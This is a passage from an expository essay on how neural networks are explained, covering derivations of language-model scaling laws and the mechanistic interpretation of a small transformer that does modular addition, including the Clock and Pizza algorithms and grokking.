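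A strict reading of the definition may exclude the Dallas graph too. The graph does not explain where its error terms come from, nor does it explain the attention, and a causal-mechanistic explanation is not supposed to have such gaps. It seems better to treat the absence of gaps as an ideal, because otherwise hardly any published work would qualify.

The "Texas" features do better by another standard in the same paper, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model mistake one thing for another. The "Texas" features are active on text about Texas, "Austin" becomes less likely without them, and replacing them with "California" features makes the model answer as if Dallas were in California.

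Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to recover. The XOR results make it harder to know when someone has found that explanation, but they don't refute the view, since there could be one correct account even if current tests cannot identify it.

Some philosophers would instead explain the model's answer by a general law. Erasmus and colleagues argue that deriving a network's output from its configuration and input satisfies the covering-law model of explanation, with the configuration as the law. Schuster and Boge (2025) reply in *How can we trust opaque systems* that a network's configuration is probably not a law, and that the proposal has little to do with how researchers explain networks.

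Schuster and Boge think that the same phenomenon can have several good explanations of different types, depending on what someone wants to know. A causal trace is the right type for explaining why Claude said "Austin" when the prompt mentioned Dallas. But no trace of a single answer could explain why larger language models make fewer errors than smaller ones, because that is a regularity across many networks.

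## Why larger models have lower error: deriving scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, and the improvement follows a simple formula. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

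Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out of the count those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. When there was plenty of text to train on, the loss was close to

*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of weights and *N*₀ is a constant. This is a power law, because the loss is proportional to a fixed power of *N*. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. For large models trained on a limited amount of text, the loss followed a similar formula with the number of tokens in place of *N* and an exponent of 0.095. Researchers call such formulas neural scaling laws.

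In Read's terms these are empirical laws, but they already support some explanations. Researchers can change the number of weights while keeping the text and training method the same, so an interventionist can say that one of two models has a lower loss because it is larger. The formula does not show why the loss falls so slowly or how long it will keep falling.

### Fitting the curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula that covers both size and data:

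*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a lower limit on any model's error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The published exponents were about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so anyone with a fixed amount can use the fit to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase in computing on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing size and data in equal proportion, and tested this by training a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion weights and used as much computing as Gopher, which had 280 billion, but did better on a wide range of tasks.

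The published exponents did not quite agree with this advice. By the formula, the best model size grows as the computing budget to the power *β* / (*α* + *β*), which comes to 0.45, whereas equal growth requires 0.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fit was wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the printed values worse. The error margins were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but there had probably been fewer than 500. The corrected values of *α* and *β* are about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a power of 0.51.

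Later work has confirmed the practical advice more clearly than the exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio stays at about 20 tokens per weight under three ways of counting Chinchilla's weights. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the fitted values change depending on whether one fits the loss or its logarithm. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of values for the five unknown numbers and keeps the best result. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell whether very different values would have fitted almost as well.

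The law may also fail outside the range where researchers fitted it. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the law's form and constants may depend on the type of network and the range of sizes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as "a local empirical model". Someone who extrapolates it is like Read's naturalist sailing east from Singapore. A good derivation should help by showing what the law depends on.

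The exponents 0.076 and 0.35 differ mostly because the fit that gave 0.35 included a floor and the fit that gave 0.076 did not. Suppose, using round numbers close to the corrected fit, that the floor is 1.8 and that a model with 100 million weights has a loss of 2.6, so that 0.8 of its loss is avoidable. With an exponent of 0.35, a model ten times as large reduces the avoidable loss to 0.36, and its total loss is 2.16. Fitting the same two totals without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.08. Theories that try to derive 0.076 and theories that try to derive 0.35 are therefore explaining different descriptions of much the same curve.

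### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) offered one of the first derivations in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They assumed that a network effectively places its data in a space with a modest number of dimensions, *d*, and uses its weights to divide that space into small regions.

In their toy version, the task is to approximate a smooth function on a *d*-dimensional cube. We cut the cube into *N* smaller cubes with sides of length *s*, so *N* = *s*^−*d*, and use a linear function inside each. The error of a linear approximation is proportional to *s*², so the squared error is proportional to *s*⁴. Since *s* = *N*^(−1/*d*), this gives

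*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

In eight dimensions, for example, halving the sides takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many cubes and makes the loss 16 times smaller. That is an exponent of 0.5, about what earlier researchers had found for classifying images. The exponent of 0.076 for language would require about 53 dimensions.

Anyone can find a value of *d* that gives the right exponent, and Sharma and Kaplan acknowledged that for real data the theory would be "tautological" without a separate way to measure *d*. They estimated *d* from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's activations. The theory did very well when networks learned to imitate randomly built "teacher" networks, where the researchers could set the number of dimensions. It did much worse on language, where the measured dimension was at least 90.

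This does not strictly refute the theory, because 4/*d* is only a lower bound on the exponent. With 90 dimensions the bound is 0.044, and 0.076 is above it. However, the theory then explains why the exponent is at least 0.044 but not why it is 0.076.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). They also identified conditions under which the exponent should be 1 whatever the data are like, such as when the training set grows while a small model stays the same size. Where the exponent should depend on *d*, they described their results for ordinary image collections as "less clear" than those for teacher networks.

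Some researchers use the theory in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules, and infers that the data have at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4, dimensions. The inferred dimension may be correct, but calculating it this way does not test the theory. Nor does the exponent explain the dimension, just as a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height, even though the height can be calculated from it.

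### Learning the common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from what a model has to learn in order to predict text, such as continuing a numbered list or closing a quotation. They made three assumptions:

- Knowledge comes in separate skills, each of which a model has either learned or not.
- Models learn the most frequently needed skills first.
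- The frequency with which text requires the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to *k*^−(*a*+1), for some positive number *a*.

Suppose for simplicity that each token requires one skill. The loss is *ℓ* on tokens whose skill the model has learned and *ℓ* + *g* on all others. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of

*L*ₙ = *ℓ* + *g* × (share of tokens that require an unlearned skill)

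The unlearned skills are those with *k* > *n*, so their share is proportional to the sum of *k*^−(*a*+1) over all *k* above *n*. For large *n* we can replace the sum with an integral:

∫ₙ^∞ *k*^−(*a*+1) d*k* = *n*^−*a* / *a*

Therefore *L*ₙ − *ℓ* ∝ *n*^−*a*, and the avoidable loss falls as a power of the number of skills.

If *a* = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A model that has learned 10 skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8% of tokens, and a model that has learned 100 lacks it for 0.6%. With *a* = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, learning ten times as many skills reduces the avoidable loss by only about 17%, because so much of the text depends on rare skills.

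Two more assumptions connect this to model size and the amount of data. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to *N* and the size exponent is *a*. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from *D* examples has a frequency proportional to 1/*D*. Then *n* ∝ *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), so the data exponent is *a*/(*a*+1).

The theory thus predicts the data exponent from the size exponent, and the data exponent should always be the smaller. For Kaplan and colleagues' size exponent of 0.076, it predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues thought that published results were too messy to decide the question, though they noted that Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents fitted their prediction slightly better than the rival prediction that the two are equal. After the correction, those exponents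 fit the rival prediction better. With a size exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the corrected value is 0.37, which is much closer to equality.

They also tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways if it were trained on them. If each group corresponds to a skill, the sizes of the groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but also with any size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. When they tried the method on an artificial task with a known exponent of −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

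The artificial task is better evidence that the mechanism can work. It consisted of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The network mastered each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average of these sudden improvements was a smooth power law. However, the exponent for training time was 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29. Language also looks less tidy than the puzzles, since the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes instead of at one. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

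### Packing features into too few dimensions

Sparse autoencoders rely on the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the same idea to explain why larger models have lower error. Its toy network compresses a long list of features into *m* numbers, where *m* is the network's width, and is trained to recover the list from them.

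If the network gives each feature its own direction, it can represent only *m* features and ignores the rest. The loss then depends on how common the ignored features are, and when frequencies follow a power law, the result is the same as Michaud and colleagues'. But a network can also represent all the features in directions that overlap slightly, so the features interfere with each other. For many directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/*m*. The loss comes from these overlaps, so it is also proportional to 1/*m*, and doubling the width halves it.

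Liu and colleagues changed how tightly the network packed its features by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. They also tried feature frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially and linearly. The loss was close to a power law in all three cases when packing was tight, but when packing was loose it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. An interventionist should value this experiment because it shows when the frequencies make a difference. If a few features are much more common than the others, the exponent rises above 1 even with tight packing, but word frequencies in ordinary language are not that uneven.

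In four families of real language models, the overlaps fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the avoidable loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, Liu and colleagues estimated that the number of weights grew as *m*^2.52, so a size exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of about 0.88. Both width exponents are slightly below 1, by about twice the stated error.

The gap may be related to depth, which the toy network leaves out. Wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues do not know how much of the improvement comes from the extra layers, so they cannot predict the exponent for the total number of weights. They expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion weights, which have tended to grow by adding layers.

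### Measuring the text first

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) deduced the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. The other is how much uncertainty about the next token falls given more of the preceding tokens.

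1. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart is proportional to *n*^−*β*. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)
2. In a sample of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about *P*^(−1/2). A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than this, so it can make use of tokens up to a distance proportional to *P*^(1/(2*β*)).
3. Given the previous *n* tokens, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to *n*^−*γ*.
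4. If a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, its avoidable loss is proportional to *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, *γ* is 0.325 and *β* is 0.88. A model therefore needs about 3.4 times as much text to double the distance it can use, which reduces the avoidable loss by about 20%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

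Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range for the stories and all of it for Wikipedia. The theory also predicts how quickly a model learns to use tokens at each distance, and the learning curves for different distances nearly coincided when the researchers rescaled them by *β* and *γ*.

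The measurement of *γ* is not fully independent, because it comes from the losses of trained networks. For long contexts, there are too many word sequences to count directly. Several kinds of network gave similar values, as did a method based on counting, which suggests that *γ* is a property of the text rather than of the networks. For Wikipedia, the correlations did not follow a single power law, so Cagnetta and colleagues used only the part covering distances up to about 32 tokens.

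### Comparing the derivations

The table compares each theory with the most relevant measurement on language.

| What sets the exponent | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension of the data (Sharma and Kaplan) | Size exponent of at least 4/*d*; 0.044 if *d* = 90 | 0.076 |
| Frequency of skills (Michaud and colleagues) | Group sizes fall with exponent −1.08 | −1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2 |
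| Overlap between features (Liu and colleagues) | Width exponent of 1 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Correlations and uncertainty in text (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Data exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 | Agreement over most of the range tested |

Scientists knew the exponent for language before they produced most of these derivations. Kaplan helped publish the law and, three months later, the first theory of it. Knowing the result first is no objection by itself, since Newton knew Kepler's laws before he deduced them. It becomes a problem when a theory contains a number that its supporters can adjust to fit the result. In the frequency theory that number is *a*. Nobody measured it before deducing the exponent from it, so the theory could have fitted 0.2 as easily as 0.076. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues has no such number, and it could have failed on either text. In this it resembles Newton's comparison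 of the Moon with a falling stone, which used separate measurements of the two accelerations.

Several of the derivations also assume a power law in order to derive one. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies of skills follow a power law, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume two power laws for text. If the frequencies of skills fell exponentially, the same reasoning would make the loss fall exponentially with the number of skills. These derivations are still better than deducing Kepler's laws from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law, because their premises are about text and their conclusion is about networks, so they show what would change the exponent. But they don't explain why the loss follows a power law at all unless somebody can explain the power laws in text.

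*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Debowski, 2025) deduces a scaling law from Zipf's law, by which the *k*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*. The deduction passes through intermediate laws about vocabulary and uncertainty, and Debowski concludes that the deeper question is why uncertainty in language follows a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) starts a step further back and derives a power law for skills from percolation, a model in which random links join points into clusters of very different sizes. This would help explain scaling if real text is organized in that way.

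Power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found it in networks trained on random walks around graphs, where the data contained no explicit power law. Given this result and those of Liu and colleagues, a power law in the loss is weak evidence for any particular theory. A 2024 review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, had already listed at least three distinct explanations of power-law scaling.

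Experiments could distinguish these theories. If researchers made rare words more common in the training text but kept the same vocabulary, the exponent for size should change under the frequency theory but stay nearly the same under tight packing. If overlap is the main problem, adding layers without adding width should help little. More than one theory could also be right, because overlap concerns a model's size and detectable correlations concern its data, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a separate term for each.

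### General laws and interpretability

People who study the insides of neural networks have reasons to care about such laws. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed an Explanatory Virtues Framework for judging mechanistic explanations. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science, one of which values deducing facts from general laws. They recommend that researchers look for explanations that unify different findings and for principles that hold across networks.

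This is compatible with their definition of mechanistic explanation, which excludes explanations that cite only a general law, if a law can improve a mechanistic explanation but not replace the mechanism. The theory of overlapping features is an example. The crowding that makes single neurons hard to label would also explain why wider models have lower loss, and Liu and colleagues could check this explanation by measuring overlaps inside real models.

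The framework also includes the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The frequency theory does poorly by this criterion because *a* is so easy to vary. A better way to identify skills would improve the theory and directly help interpretability. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network means listing its skills.

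### Whether to expect a general theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, simple regularities that physicists later deduced from more fundamental theories. They expect learning mechanics to predict averages such as the loss, but not everything a network does, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. They hope that interpretability will relate to learning mechanics as biology relates to physics.

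Simon and colleagues' strongest argument is that nothing about training is hidden. Researchers write the rules of a network's training themselves, whereas Newton had to infer the law of gravitation from the motions of the planets. They can record every weight at every step and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues also point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and to behaviour that recurs across networks of different designs.

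There are also good reasons for doubt. Knowing the rules of a system does not guarantee a useful theory of it. Simon and colleagues accept that the interaction of so many weights is the main difficulty, and that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, with little help from theory. Earlier mathematical theories worked well for simple learning systems but could not explain why large networks perform as well as they do on new data. The practical success of scaling laws does not settle whether a useful theory is possible, because engineers can use a fitted curve without knowing why it holds.

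A separate difficulty is that, if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the exponent depends on facts about the text, which Mill would call collocations. No theory of learning could then derive 0.185 without those facts, just as Newton's laws alone could not give Jupiter's distance from the Sun. A general theory might still supply the formula *γ*/(2*β*) and state which networks it applies to. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, because these do not learn quickly enough from the tokens within their reach.

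Simon and colleagues want the theory to include the limits beyond which it stops working, and the best current derivation, by Cagnetta and colleagues, is still far from doing so. They tested it on models that could use a few tens of tokens. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and the correlations in the Wikipedia articles already followed a different pattern beyond about 32 tokens.

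## A small network that does modular addition

The derivations of scaling laws concern a network's average error, not how it gets any particular answer. Researchers know much more about this in tiny networks that do only one thing. The best-understood example adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this network and worked out from its weights how it does the sum.

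People do modular addition when they work out that four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. It takes two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it had not just memorised answers.

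### Adding angles on a circle

A smaller modulus makes the method easier to follow. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly round a circle, they are about 51.4° apart, with 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A full turn doesn't change the position, just as subtracting 7 from 5 + 4 doesn't change the remainder after division by 7.

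The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two trigonometric identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.223, −0.975) and those of 4 are (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 for the cosine and 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975 for the sine, which are the coordinates of 2.

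Finally, the network compares this point with the point for every candidate answer. Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise. The network does all this on several circles at once. On the second circle each number is two places further round than the one before, and on the third, three places. The number of places is the circle's frequency.

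| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

On any one circle, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Over all three circles together, the margin is 3.5, because different wrong answers come closest on each circle.

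With 113 numbers, one circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and the number that is 8 higher scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the other number scores about 1.4.

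### Removing the circles

The first sign of this method was that the network's weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Nanda and colleagues then checked whether its logits fit the formula

logit of *c* ≈ Σ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where the sum is over the five frequencies *k*, and *α*ₖ is the importance of each circle. With only five adjustable numbers, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million logits.

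The researchers also intervened on the network, because a close fit to its outputs doesn't show what produces them. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple combinations of sines and cosines, the network's loss rose by only 3%. The algorithm needs ten directions in the activations of the neuron layer, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Removing everything except those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

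By an interventionist's standards, these results are unusually good, and far better than any attribution graph has given for a language model. The network's ability to add depends almost entirely on the ten directions, and everything else in that layer makes it slightly worse. One formula applies to all 12,769 questions, so the explanation covers the regularity as well as the particular facts.

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neuron layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Each neuron in this network adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. It is not obvious how such units could carry out the multiplications in the trigonometric identities.

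### Clocks and pizzas

"It runs the circle algorithm" would be an informative explanation by class if other networks trained on this task ran it too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that many seem not to run it. They called the circle algorithm the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza, in networks whose attention layer always gives both inputs equal weight.

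The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example with 7 numbers, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle in the direction 231.4°. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, which is again the position of 2. The method works less well for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, but the midpoint of 5 and 1 is only 0.22 from it. Other circles can make up for this. On the circle with frequency 2, for example, 5 and 1 are neighbours.

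The two algorithms therefore imply different scores. If *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers, a candidate's score on one circle is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Under Pizza, the network should favor the correct answer less strongly when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with equal attention, and the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. As they gradually restored normal attention in other networks, those networks switched rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

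Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The standard for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have had slightly irregular circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

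Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a wider class. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements combine to give a third and every combination can be undone. Adding modulo 113 is one example, and rearranging five objects is another. They proposed that the networks turn each element into a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm. They distinguished strong universality, the claim that similar training always produces the same circuits, from weak universality, the claim that networks share principles but apply them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their evidence favoured the weak form, because networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different sets of matrices.

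Even the shared principle is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit.

McCracken and colleagues proposed their own common description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the only number in both sets is 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime like 113 can't be factored this way, but they argue that networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer to the numbers near the right position on that circle, and only the right answer is near the right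 position on every circle.

This class meets Hempel's requirement because it implies something that was not built into it, that the number of circles should grow only logarithmically with the modulus. By their theorem, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies are enough for an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score, and twelve are enough when the modulus is ten thousand times as large. In trained networks, the number of circles did grow roughly logarithmically, whether or not the modulus was prime.

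*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, goes further and argues that the Clock does not occur naturally. The researchers compared hundreds of networks and also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one group of that network's neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and these were the coordinates of the midpoint, as in Pizza.

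A network that averages the points can still have outputs like the Clock's. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a Pizza-type network and found that the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Extra waves at twice each main frequency compensated where the Pizza method is weak. So the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported is not by itself evidence for Clock over Pizza.

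Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a modulus of 59, and nobody seems to have settled whether their conclusion applies to the original network. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from 2026, still describes that network as a Clock and uses a version of it to study how networks transfer what they learn between languages. If the critics are right, Nanda and colleagues were correct about the circles and the final comparison but wrong about how the network combines the two inputs.

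Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on the purpose, as with the types of measles virus. A researcher can treat them alike when asking how many circles a network needs, but has to distinguish them when asking which sums are hardest for it.

### Shorter proofs

Anyone can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 12,769 questions, without understanding anything about circles.

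Gross and colleagues suggested a way to tell the difference in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without checking every input. The less computation the proof needs, the more they have understood. If the proof guarantees much less than the network achieves, their account has probably missed something. Gross and colleagues tried this on small networks that pick out the largest of several numbers, and found that more understanding led to shorter proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

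Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition, and in doing so filled the gap that Nanda and colleagues had left in the neuron layer, at least for networks of the Pizza type. These networks have to double the angle of the midpoint. The neurons that work on one circle each respond most strongly to a particular direction *φ*, and the directions are spread fairly evenly all the way round. Adding up the neurons' outputs is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be

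∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *φ* runs from −π to π and ReLU means "keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero". The left side contains half the angle of *a* + *b*, and the right side contains the whole angle. So the neurons never have to multiply two inputs together, and their combined output still has the form the algorithm needs.

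Checking this by brute force would require passing all 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs through a layer with tens of thousands of weights, which takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. Yip and colleagues instead calculated a limit on the error directly from the weights, and the number of steps this took was roughly proportional to the number of weights. The calculation guarantees that the neurons' estimate is off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the circle. The actual errors are between 3% and 5%.

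A guarantee that the error is below 100% is informative, and it covers every input. But the gap between the guaranteed and actual errors shows how much the researchers haven't explained. They think errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but they don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. The account also fits some networks better than others. They trained 151 networks with different random starting weights, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among the circles in those 100 networks, 82% had actual errors below 10%, and for these the typical guarantee was 40%.

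Proof length seems a better measure of explanation than Friedman's count of independent laws, because it doesn't depend on what evidence people have. These deductions also avoid the flagpole problem, since they run from the weights to the answers the weights produce. However, a shorter proof need not teach anyone anything new, and Gross and colleagues acknowledged that theirs had not led to new kinds of insight. They said a key obstacle was that small errors with no pattern add up from one step of the proof to the next.

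### Why training finds circles

A proof about the finished network takes its weights as given. Someone might also want to deduce that training will produce circles.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an influential derivation based on the margin, which is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit among the wrong answers. Under certain conditions, training that lowers the loss while keeping the weights small tends towards the largest margin that weights of a given size can produce. According to McCracken and colleagues, the paper's result is that the margin in a simple kind of network is largest when each neuron uses a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

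The example with 7 numbers shows why more circles help. The right answer wins by 0.38 with one circle, by 1.60 with two and by 3.50 with three. If we divide by the number of circles, so that a network gains nothing just by having more of them, the margins are 0.38, 0.80 and 1.17.

For a modulus of 113, using every frequency would mean 56 circles, but the transformer uses five. The derivation covers networks that receive each number in a fixed form, whereas the transformer learns its own list of coordinates for each number. McCracken and colleagues found that adding such a learned list, or a second layer, reduces the number of circles from about half the modulus to a handful, but they do not know why.

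Knowing the best solution also doesn't show that training will reach it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) therefore tracks how strong each wave in the weights becomes during ordinary training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that breaking the weights into waves at the outset assumes that waves matter to the task. It tries to deduce from the statistics of the training examples which waves will grow.

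No general derivation could yield the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 by itself, because they depend on the network's starting weights. In Mill's terms, the starting weights are a collocation.

### Grokking

The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but still did badly on questions outside the training set. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on those other questions rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. The circle algorithm does not explain this regularity about training, since a network could in principle have learned the same algorithm straight away.

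Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to study the delay and found that the mechanism changed gradually, even though accuracy on new questions improved suddenly. They saved the network at many points in training and measured how well it did using only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. The circles then formed slowly until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new questions hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering.

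They linked the last stage to weight decay, which keeps the weights small. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and with no weight decay or similar restraint, it did not happen. Varma and colleagues turned this into a more general explanation. Memorising takes more weight with every extra training question, while an algorithm takes the same amount however many questions there are. Above a certain number of questions, the algorithm needs less weight than memorising, so weight decay eventually pushes the network towards it.

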